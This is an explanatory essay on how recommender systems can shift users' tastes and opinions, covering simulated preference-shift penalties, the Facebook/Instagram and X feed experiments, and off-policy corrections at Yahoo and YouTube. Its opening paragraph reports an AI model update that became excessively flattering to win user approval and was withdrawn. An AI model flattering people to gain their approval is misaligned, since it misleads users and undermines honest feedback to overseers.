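Trials that measure whether users like a model are unlikely to catch a related fault, which is winning approval through flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained afterward that its standard tests had looked good and that users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company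 had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had also added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode is not evidence that the update changed anyone's tastes or beliefs.

### Predicting and penalizing changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before deploying a new recommender, designers estimate how it would change its users. They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true tastes they could observe.

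Each user's taste u is a direction on a circle, and so is each item x. Engagement with an item is the product xᵀu, which is highest when the two directions match and negative when they are opposed. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to how common it is in the list, multiplied by

e^(β xᵀu),

where β controls how predictable the user is. If the directions are arrows of length one and both items are equally common, a user with β = 1 is about seven times as likely to pick a perfect match as its opposite. With β = 4, the ratio is about 3,000.

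Users started near 130 degrees. Predictability had one peak at 80 degrees, where β was 1, and a higher one at 270, where β was 4. After each choice, users moved toward tastes they expected the system to satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. A recommender could therefore raise engagement by changing what users expected to see until they moved to a part of the circle where they were more predictable.

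The researchers compared a short-term system, which maximized immediate engagement, with a long-term one, which used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The long-term system moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. Limiting the system to immediate engagement reduced this effect but did not prevent it. Jiang and colleagues' simulation, in which interests drifted with repeated exposure, is consistent with this result.

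To discourage such changes, Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One measures how much the chosen items would have engaged the user with their initial tastes. The other uses the tastes that the user would have developed under a recommender that showed items at random, which the paper calls "natural preference shifts." In the experiments, the two terms and current engagement had equal weight. These are the totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

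| System | Engagement, current tastes | Engagement, initial tastes | Engagement, tastes under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system had the highest engagement, but users with their original tastes would have found its items slightly worse than neutral. The penalty kept tastes much closer to both reference points. It also cut the long-term system's engagement by about 30 percent, to below even that of the short-term system without a penalty, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. A company that earns money from engagement might well reject the penalty. The penalized system's high scores on the other two measures are less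 impressive than they look, because the researchers trained it to maximize them.

A real operator cannot observe users' tastes, so the team also trained a neural network to infer them from the lists that earlier recommenders had shown and the items users had picked. The team then used the network to simulate how users would respond to a new system. An operator can use this method to test for changes in taste before deployment, which a test of predictive accuracy does not do.

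The estimates ranked the long-term systems correctly but were too favorable to the harmful one, which was trained on the simulated responses without a penalty. The network estimated its combined score on the three measures at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. It also estimated that users would like the system's items if their tastes had developed under a random recommender, when in fact they would have disliked them. For the penalized system, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. Large errors about a harmful system are likely if it leads users into situations that earlier recommenders rarely produced, because the network has few examples of those situations to learn from.

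The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. When the researchers deliberately made that assumption somewhat wrong, the method still inferred tastes well but predicted users' choices less accurately, which a real operator could check. But the researchers had designed the simulated users so that a long-term system would gain by changing them. The experiment shows that a system can change users in this way and that a penalty can reduce the effect, but it doesn't estimate how often commercial systems do it.

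### Changes that users would welcome

People often want their tastes to develop. Suppose a listener who knows only pop comes to love jazz through a recommender, but would have stayed with pop under random recommendations. If engagement is 1 with a song that matches a given taste and 0 with any other song, a jazz song now scores 1 for the listener's current taste and 0 for both reference points, their initial taste and their taste under random recommendations. The total is 1, whereas each pop song would have scored 3 if the system had kept the listener on pop. The penalty therefore counts heavily against a change the listener may welcome.

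Carroll and colleagues call their reference points "safe shifts". They accept that the method will penalize some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe changes will be complete. They also say a system should not actively try to keep tastes static, and they intend a large departure from the reference points to prompt further investigation.

A random recommender is also not a neutral reference point, because it shows more of whatever the catalog contains most of. On a site with 10,000 pop songs and 100 jazz songs, using it as the baseline would mean treating the tastes people develop from hearing mostly pop as their natural tastes. In the simulation, random recommendations also moved users' tastes, toward the region opposite the one the unpenalized systems favored.

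Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the reward for changing users without adding one for keeping them the same. A good argument in a recommended article could still change a reader's mind. This approach avoids penalizing the jazz listener, but it does not prevent accidental changes, including the drift that Carroll and colleagues' short-term system produced.

Neither approach involves asking users which changes they want. A platform could ask, but users whose tastes have already changed may approve of the result because of that change. The platform would also need to ask them beforehand, when they may not yet know what they could come to enjoy.

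## Facebook, Instagram and X: switching feed algorithms off and on

In the simulations, users' interests drifted with repeated exposure because researchers had programmed that drift into the model. Researchers can test how a feed affects real people by randomly assigning users to different feeds and surveying them afterward. One team switched the algorithm off for some Facebook and Instagram users and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. On X, another team also switched the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, and their opinions became more conservative on several issues.

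### Three months without the algorithm

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the research and employed some of the authors, but the academics had the final say over the text. The team recruited adult users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly selected group had a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the algorithmic feed.

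The change had large effects on what people saw. Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* reproduces the team's announcement, which gives these figures:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5 percent | Up 15.2 percent | 5.3 percent | Up 4.8 percent |
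| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6 percent | Up 68.8 percent | 1.3 percent | Up 22.1 percent |
| Uncivil | 3.2 percent | Down 43 percent | 1.6 percent | No decrease |

Participants with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with the algorithmic feed. Their daily use was 37 percent above the average US user's, compared with 73 percent above for the algorithmic group.

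Guess and colleagues expected the chronological feed to reduce issue polarization (the distance between opposing sides on policy) and affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one). According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), they also expected it to reduce political knowledge and participation. They found no significant change in any of these.

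The team suggested several reasons. Three months may be too short, and people also get political information elsewhere. Participants with chronological feeds also still saw posts from friends who had algorithmic feeds. If the algorithm showed a friend an article and the friend shared it, the article could reach the participant anyway. The experiment therefore tested the effect of changing one person's feed on a platform where nearly everyone else kept the algorithm.

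Changing everyone's feed might have other effects. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello simulated this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), using a model fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In the simulation, when everyone had a chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. But the model covers retweets, not opinions, and it restarts from real data each month, so the effects of a new feed do not carry over from one month to the next.

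### Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation about voter fraud around the election. The participants who kept the algorithmic feed therefore did not have Facebook's usual one.

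Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021. They argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the gap in untrustworthy content that Guess and colleagues reported.

A rough estimate of the emergency changes' effect assumes that they caused the entire 24 percent drop, started on November 3 and did not affect chronological feeds. They would then have covered a little over half of the experiment. Without them, the chronological feed would have contained about 46 percent more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic feed, instead of 69 percent more. If the changes had covered the whole experiment, removing their effect would have left a difference of about 28 percent (author's calculations). The size of the gap therefore depends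 heavily on which version of the algorithm the chronological feed is compared with.

These numbers combine two definitions. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with at least two reports against them, whereas Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues note that the dates do not match exactly and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

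The algorithm probably changed more than once during the three months. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), a former congressional investigator describes 12 of the 63 measures from a leaked memo. Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords related to voter fraud on November 30, for example, and stopped some demotions of likely hate speech in early December.

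Guess and colleagues replied that their results concerned the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Guess's team had already warned in its paper that a different algorithm might give different results. An independent observer of the project said Facebook had publicly announced a change to its algorithm, but the team had not discussed the change much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

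The reply is correct that random assignment still makes the comparison fair, because both groups took part during the same weeks. But the result cannot show how Facebook's ordinary algorithm compares with a chronological feed.

The dispute's implications for the attitude results are less clear. The emergency changes probably made the two feeds differ more in untrustworthy content, yet attitudes still did not detectably change. But the chronological feed also contained less uncivil content. If these two differences pushed attitudes in opposite directions, the emergency changes could have helped their effects cancel out.

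### Switching the algorithm on

Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and two other economists did the research for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without X's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The economists recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 24 percent had been using the chronological feed and 76 percent the algorithmic one.

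The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks that summer, so some people in each starting group switched feeds and others kept the one they had been using. About 85 percent said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. The main comparisons include everyone, whether or not they complied.

These were the results at the end:

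| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 percent | 25.2 percent | 23.4 percent | 22.4 percent |
| Had a negative view of Ukrainian President Zelensky | 33.4 percent | 40.9 percent | 41.0 percent | 40.2 percent |
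| Used X no less than before | 76.8 percent | 82.1 percent | 80.5 percent | 78.9 percent |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 4.7 points toward Republican priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime (95 percent interval 0.7 to 8.7). It increased the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a negative view of Zelensky by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0).

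Switching the algorithmic feed off changed these measures by +0.9, −1.0 and −0.8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other group, so a lack of participants does not explain this. The intervals for switching off are about −1.2 to 3.1 points for policy priorities and −3.6 to 1.6 for the Trump investigations (author's calculations). Both exclude a reversal as large as the estimated effect of switching on.

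Neither switch detectably changed partisanship or affective polarization. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### Following accounts and keeping them

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm had a lasting effect through the accounts people chose to follow. To see what it promoted, they asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3 percent compared with 21.5) and fewer from news organizations (11.3 percent compared with 26.7).

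People who switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). They did not follow significantly more liberal accounts, although the algorithm also promoted liberal activists. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

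The extension also recorded what people would have seen on their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Feeds saved before the experiment showed no such difference. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had probably started on the algorithmic feed, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

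An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts from the accounts a user follows are conservative. The algorithm raises the number in the user's feed to 15, and over the next few months the user follows some of the accounts it promotes, until 15 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed are conservative too. If researchers then switch the algorithm off, they find no effect because the number stays at 15, although it would still be 10 if the user had never had the algorithm.

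More generally, let Y(past, present) be a user's opinion, with 1 for the algorithmic feed and 0 for the chronological one. The total effect of the algorithm on a regular user has two parts:

- total effect: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- effect of the present feed: Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)
- lasting effect of past use: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The total is the sum of the other two lines. Switching the algorithm off for people who already use it measures only the effect of the current feed. To measure the lasting effect as well, researchers need people who have never used the algorithm.

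In June 2016 Twitter, as X was then called, began an experiment that kept a random 1 percent of accounts off its feed algorithm. It assigned new accounts when users created them, so some people in this group had never had an algorithmic feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) used the experiment in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to study which political content the algorithm amplified. Surveying the users in the experiment could also have measured the algorithm's total effect on their opinions, except for any influence that reached them through other users' posts.

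Experiments in which people leave a platform also fit the explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. But leaving also removes everything else on the platform, so the result is weak evidence of the algorithm's own effect.

### Testing the difference between on and off

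A significant effect in one direction and a nonsignificant effect in the other do not prove that the two effects differ in size. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011), a review of articles in five leading journals, found that 79 made this mistake and 78 correctly tested the difference between the effects.

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether switching the algorithm off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on, and reported the results in their supplementary information. The published averages and p-values also allow an approximate test, because the two effects were measured in different people. If the effects were equal and opposite, they would add to zero. The p-value for that hypothesis is about 0.02 for policy priorities, 0.04 for views of Zelensky and 0.10 for the Trump investigations (author's calculations). Of the three, only the Trump result is consistent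 with a smaller effect, of perhaps two points, that disappears when the algorithm is switched off.

The evidence for asymmetry is stronger when all the questions about policy and current events are combined. Switching the algorithm on raised the team's overall index by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21), with a p-value of 0.004. Switching it off changed the index by 0.02 in the same direction. The approximate test of symmetry again gives a p-value of about 0.004. Several of the individual p-values are close to 0.02, and with many outcomes, chance could easily produce one or two such results. A combined measure is less vulnerable to this problem.

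Even if the asymmetry is real, something other than past use of the algorithm could explain it. People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, used X more often, and were more likely to be white and to have a college degree (63 percent compared with 56). Random assignment makes the estimate within each starting group credible but does not make the two groups alike. For example, people who want control over what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it.

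Gauthier and colleagues adjusted each group to match the other's recorded characteristics, and the results held. They acknowledge that unrecorded traits could still explain part of the asymmetry. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many people in the chronological group had probably used it before, so they are an imperfect stand-in for people who never had. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), adds that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

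The experiment did not directly measure whether changed opinions last. People who switched to the algorithm were still assigned to it when they answered the final survey, and the researchers did not switch them back afterward. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. T-invariant's *Social Networks* (2026) also overstates it by calling the shift irreversible. Co-author Ekaterina Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the team could not tell how long the effect lasts.

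The team measured a lasting change in the accounts people follow, and in what those accounts would show them on a chronological feed. It did not randomly assign people to follow accounts, so it cannot tell how much of the change in opinion came from the accounts they followed. Some could have come directly from posts in the algorithmic feed, or from spending more time on X. The team could have tested whether opinions stayed changed by running the experiment for another seven weeks and returning half of the newly switched group to the chronological feed.

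### What this implies for the Facebook result

The X experiment is a good reason not to treat the null result on Facebook and Instagram as proof that their algorithms have no political influence. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist quoted by Scimex, had already objected when a Meta executive cited that research as showing little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarization. The study had tested changing the algorithm for only a few months.

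But the X experiment does not show that an effect was hidden on Meta's platforms. Both experiments measured affective polarization, and on X it did not change even when the algorithm was switched on. If there was a hidden effect, it was more likely on opinions about particular issues. Facebook feeds also depend heavily on friends, and an algorithm may have less influence on whom people add as friends than on whom they follow on X.

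*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users. The researchers moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in participants' algorithmic feeds, and this changed how they felt about the other party. Changes to a feed can therefore alter affective polarization within ten days, even though the switches tested in the other two experiments had no detectable effect on it.

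### The unmeasured half of the loop

On X, the algorithm changed what people saw, and that changed which accounts they followed. This is a full feedback loop only if X also uses those follows to train or evaluate the algorithm. It probably does in some form, since following an account is an obvious sign of interest. But outside researchers cannot see the training data or how the ranking changes over time, and Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether the new follows led the algorithm to recommend more conservative accounts.

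The researchers also surveyed opinions only once after the switch, so they could not tell whether the shift was still growing. It would keep growing in a runaway loop but level off if people were making a one-time adjustment to a new feed. By the end, people who had switched to the algorithm gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. This suggests the shift was leveling off, although the two groups differed from the start.

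Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that the study could not show whether the algorithm was deliberately designed to favor conservative content or just promotes whatever keeps people on the platform. Either could start the same loop. Switching the algorithm on also raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, so a company that judged its feed by engagement would have counted the change as an improvement.

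## Yahoo and YouTube: correcting for what users were shown

Engineers who run a platform can see its training data, and they can also make a small share of its decisions at random. Responses to this random traffic do not depend on how the recommender matches items to users. In 2009, Yahoo used random traffic on its front page to test new ways of choosing articles before relying on them.

### Random articles on Yahoo's front page

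The most prominent panel on the page, the Today Module, highlighted one story at a time. Editors maintained a pool of about 20 articles, and a program chose which one to highlight. For some randomly selected visits, Yahoo instead highlighted a random article from the pool.

A live test would show how visitors respond to a new method's choices, but it takes engineering work and may give visitors a worse page. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed replaying the random traffic instead:

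1. Take the next random visit from the log, and give the new method the information about the visitor and the available articles.
2. Let the method choose an article, using what it has learned from the visits kept so far.
3. If it chooses the article that Yahoo actually showed, keep the visit, count any click, and let the method learn from the result.
4. If it chooses a different article, discard the visit, since the log has no response to that article, and leave the method unchanged.
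5. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of visits kept.

With K articles in the pool, the chance of a match is 1/K on every visit, regardless of the visitor or the article the method picks. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of visits, choices and clicks is as likely in the replay as in live use, provided visits are independent.

This method discards most of the data. A log of 40 million visits leaves about 2 million to work with if there are 20 articles, and would leave about 40 if there were a million.

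Using about 36 million random visits from one week in May 2009, the team found that a method that used visitors' characteristics would get 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard method that ignored them. A follow-up paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), checked replay results against live ones. For ten days in November 2009, a live group of visitors saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate. The replayed and live click rates were very close, for individual articles and for each day's total.

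Visitors in the live group often saw the same article repeatedly, which may have made them less likely to click. For the check, the team therefore counted consecutive views of one article by the same person as a single visit, so the agreement does not cover the effect of repeated exposure.

The team also compared three methods that kept learning during use. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, so the researchers calculated the ratio of replayed to live clicks for each method and day. If replay affects all methods equally, plotting one method's daily ratios against another's should give a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for the simplest method and one that grouped visitors by age and gender, and 1.113 for the simplest method and a fully personalized one. If the second line passes near the origin, replay misjudged the relative performance of those two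 methods by about 11 percent, almost as large as the improvement reported in the first paper.

Replay can reproduce part of a feedback loop before deployment, because the method being tested learns only from logged visits where the article shown matches its own choice. Li and colleagues give an extreme example with two articles, one that everybody clicks on and one that nobody does. A method picks one according to a random characteristic of its first visitor and shows it to everyone afterward. Each run has a click rate of either 0 or 100 percent, but the average over many runs is 50 percent. An operator worried about a runaway loop can detect this risk by running many replays and looking at the spread of results as well as the average. Replay cannot reproduce how the new method's choices would change visitors, because the people in the log saw random articles.

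### Inverse propensity weighting

Discarding most of the log is unnecessary if the operator knows each action's propensity, the probability with which the system chose it. Inverse propensity weighting keeps every record and gives more weight to actions the system rarely took. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the standard formula for estimating how a new system would perform:

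V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of visits, and rᵢ is 1 if visitor i clicked and 0 otherwise. The item shown is aᵢ, and xᵢ is the information the system had about the visitor. The old system showed that item with probability μ, and the new one would show it with probability π. Setting π to 1 for a single item and 0 for all others gives an estimate of that item's click rate, in which each click on it counts as 1/μ clicks.

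Suppose a site shows item A on 900 of 1,000 visits and gets 90 clicks, and shows item B on the other 100 and gets 20. A has more clicks in total. If the propensities were 0.9 and 0.1, dividing each item's clicks by its propensity gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 20/0.1 = 200 for B. Dividing these by the 1,000 visits gives estimated click rates of 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B.

Dividing clicks by showings would give the same answer here, but not if the system chose who saw B. Suppose half of the 1,000 visitors are fans, who click on B 30 percent of the time, and the rest click 10 percent of the time. The system shows B to 18 percent of the fans and 2 percent of the others. It gets 27 clicks from 90 fans and one from 10 others, a rate of 28 percent. The weighted estimate is (27/0.18 + 1/0.02)/1,000, or 20 percent, which is the true average for all visitors.

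In that calculation, the one click from a non-fan counts as 50. An estimate that depends on a few heavily weighted records can change a great deal by chance. For an item with click rate q and propensity p, the variance of the estimate is (q/p − q²)/n. If q is 20 percent, rare exposure has these effects:

| Probability of showing the item | Standard error after 1,000 visits | Visits needed for a standard error of 1 point |
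|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.9 points | 3,600 |
| 10 percent | 4.4 points | 19,600 |
| 1 percent | 14 points | 200,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 45 points | 2 million |
| 0 | No estimate possible | No number is enough |

An item that the site never showed has no clicks to weight, so the formula gives it a value of zero however much people would like it. If a new system would show such an item on 30 percent of visits and get clicks on a quarter of them, the estimate of the system's click rate is 7.5 percentage points too low. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, warn that many real systems leave some items unshown, particularly when there are many items, and that existing methods can fail catastrophically as a result. They consider three remedies: excluding the missing items, predicting responses to them from other data, and allowing only new systems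 that stay close to the old one. Only the second estimates how people would respond to the missing items, and it relies on an assumption to do so.

The same weights can correct a model's training. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes dividing the prediction error for each rating by the probability of observing that rating, so that rarely rated items count as much as if everyone had rated them.

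### YouTube's correction

YouTube has millions of videos, too many for Yahoo's approach. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied propensity weights to one of the programs that select candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks, for the home page and the panel beside a video. The program learned from users' responses to videos chosen by its earlier versions and by other recommenders on the site.

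The team showed the problem in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. An earlier system favored the worst items, choosing the 1-point item ten times as often as the 10-point item. Without a correction, a new system trained on the log of those choices would choose each item in proportion to its value multiplied by its past frequency. It would choose the best item only 4.5 percent of the time, as often as the worst. With the correction, the new system learned to choose the best item every time.

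The correction weights each training example by π/β, where π is the new model's probability of recommending the video and β is the earlier systems' probability. YouTube could not record β directly because many recommenders contributed to the log, the team did not control all of them, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. The team therefore trained a second part of the neural network to estimate β from past recommendations. YouTube's correction depends on the accuracy of this estimate, whereas Yahoo had set its probabilities itself and so knew them.

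The team capped the weights at e³, or about 20, to limit the influence of rare recommendations. If earlier systems recommended a video once in 1,000 opportunities and the new model would recommend it once in ten, the weight should be 100, but the cap reduces it to about 20. This makes training more stable but leaves some of the old bias in place, particularly for the videos that earlier systems recommended least.

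Another adjustment, the "top-K" correction, accounts for YouTube recommending several videos at once. It multiplies the weight by K(1 − π)^(K−1), with K set to 16. The multiplier is about 14 when π is 1 percent and about 0.6 when π is 20 percent. Training therefore promotes a video much less once it is likely to appear on the page, which leaves room for others.

The team tested these changes on live users:

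| Change | Time spent watching | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing some videos by chance, with likelier ones favored | No significant change | |
| Training on data from the 5 percent of users who received such choices | Up 0.07 percent | |
| Weighting by π/β | No significant change | Videos viewed up 0.53 percent |
| Adding the top-K correction | Up 0.85 percent | Videos viewed down 0.16 percent |
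| Raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 | Down 0.52 percent | |

With the weights, the share of nominations going to videos other than the previously most nominated ones nearly tripled. This is good evidence that the correction weakened a rich-get-richer effect in the training data. The evidence that users benefited is weaker. Users viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues interpret as greater enjoyment, but people may also view more videos because they abandon more of them.

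The tests do not show what happens after many rounds of retraining. In the test of the weights, nearly all the training data still came from users of the uncorrected model. The team notes that once YouTube adopted a change, the improved system supplied the data for the next experiment, so later results could not be compared with the earlier system. The gains in the table therefore cannot simply be added together.

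Chen and colleagues rejected fully random recommendations because they were likely to produce inappropriate suggestions and a bad experience for users. Instead, they drew only from videos that the model already rated fairly highly. This gives more information about plausible alternatives, but none about videos that the model has wrongly rated low.

### Random traffic in 2025 and 2026

YouTube has since used more random choices to predict how a change in ranking would affect measures such as the number of likes (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *ACT*). For a small fraction of requests, the site picks two random videos from those already nominated and shows them in prominent positions. Engineers base their predictions on the responses and can repeat the calculation daily. Across 100 past live tests, the predictions for one such measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes, accounting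 for about two thirds of the variation.

*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent stream of random traffic on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The system occasionally inserts a randomly chosen video at a random position in a user's feed, bypassing all ranking. It stores users' responses to these videos separately and uses them to train the part of the model that makes the final recommendations. Another part learns from the much larger log of ordinary traffic.

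*When Category Means Move* (2026) examines a dataset that Kuaishou had released earlier, from a temporary version of this experiment. The random videos came from a pool of 7,583 left after the company filtered out spam such as advertisements. Users' responses to these videos can correct comparisons within that pool, but not judgments about the rest of the site.

Some companies instead learn from user behavior outside the recommender. Google Discover, a news and article feed, removes items that a model predicts will lose relevance. In *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) trained that model on clicks in search results, so what the feed showed did not directly determine the model's training data. But search rankings also influence clicks, so algorithms still affect this data.

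### Groups kept off a new system

Showing users random items lets a platform measure how they respond to individual recommendations. To measure effects that build up over time, the platform can keep a random group of users, called a holdout or holdback, off a new system for months.

Netflix ran a test with 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement released during the test. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37 percent and reduced the concentration of plays on the same titles by 1.2 percent. All the researchers worked for Netflix. The result does not contradict the Amazon simulations, in which recommendations concentrated demand, because Netflix compared a newer recommender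 with an older one rather than with no recommender.

Spotify also trains on its holdback data. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) used the listening of held-back users to estimate what people would have streamed without a recommendation. In a live test, the resulting model showed 7 percent fewer recommendations with no significant fall in how much recommended content people consumed.

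Long experiments occasionally overturn the results of short ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Facebook once removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the holdout group's after three months.

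Participants generally thought such reversals were rare. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95 percent of the time. But two months would have been too short to reveal Facebook's reversal, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Tests typically last between three days and three months. Long experiments are expensive, so companies usually reserve them for their most important changes.

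A holdout can also fail to keep the old and new systems separate if both train on the same pool of data, because each then learns from the other's choices. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias." For example, a new system that explores more would improve the old one's data, making the new system's advantage look smaller. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this in their test of exploratory data by dividing users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 percent. They trained one model on the first two groups and another on the first and third, so both had equal amounts of data but only one learned from the exploratory choices. Complete separation creates another problem, since a model that learns from a small group may behave differently once it has everyone's data.

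Even with a holdout, a company may notice a possible feedback loop without explaining it. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a model that triggers shopping recommendations. Pinterest's engineers had a holdout with a known 50/50 split and excluded records with extreme weights from part of the training, but the model still triggered recommendations gradually less often from month to month. The engineers observed no harm and left a full analysis of feedback to future work.

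### Users whose tastes have already changed

Weighting corrects for who saw what, but random traffic still reaches people the system has already influenced. Suppose a music service plays its listeners mostly pop for a year. It then offers them random songs, and they play 20 percent of the pop songs and 5 percent of the jazz songs. Both figures are correct for these listeners today. After a more varied year, they might have played 15 percent of the jazz songs, but the random traffic can't show this. It also excludes listeners who left because they disliked pop.

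The mathematics of YouTube's correction contains the same gap. The full weight for a recommendation a to a user in state s begins with two factors:

[d_π(s) / d_β(s)] × [π(a | s) / β(a | s)]

The first factor compares how often users would reach that state, which includes their current interests, under the new and old systems. Chen and colleagues left out this comparison, along with a third factor for later recommendations, because the full weights can vary enormously. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several recommendations in a row but still omits the comparison of user states, which it says cannot be computed in practice.

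A holdout measures only the changes in users that happen after it begins. Netflix's subscribers, like most of the participants on X, had used the algorithm before the test. To measure the full effect, Netflix would have to randomly assign new users to groups when they join, as Twitter did from 2016, and keep them in those groups for years.

### Random patrols

The police equivalent would be to send a share of patrols to randomly chosen places, so that every place has some chance of a visit and the probabilities are known. The method of discarding some discovered incidents requires both conditions.

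Choosing some locations at random might reduce crime coverage only slightly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, replacing two of PredPol's 40 daily boxes with random ones would have lowered the share of target crimes inside the boxes from 4.7 to about 4.5 percent (author's calculation).

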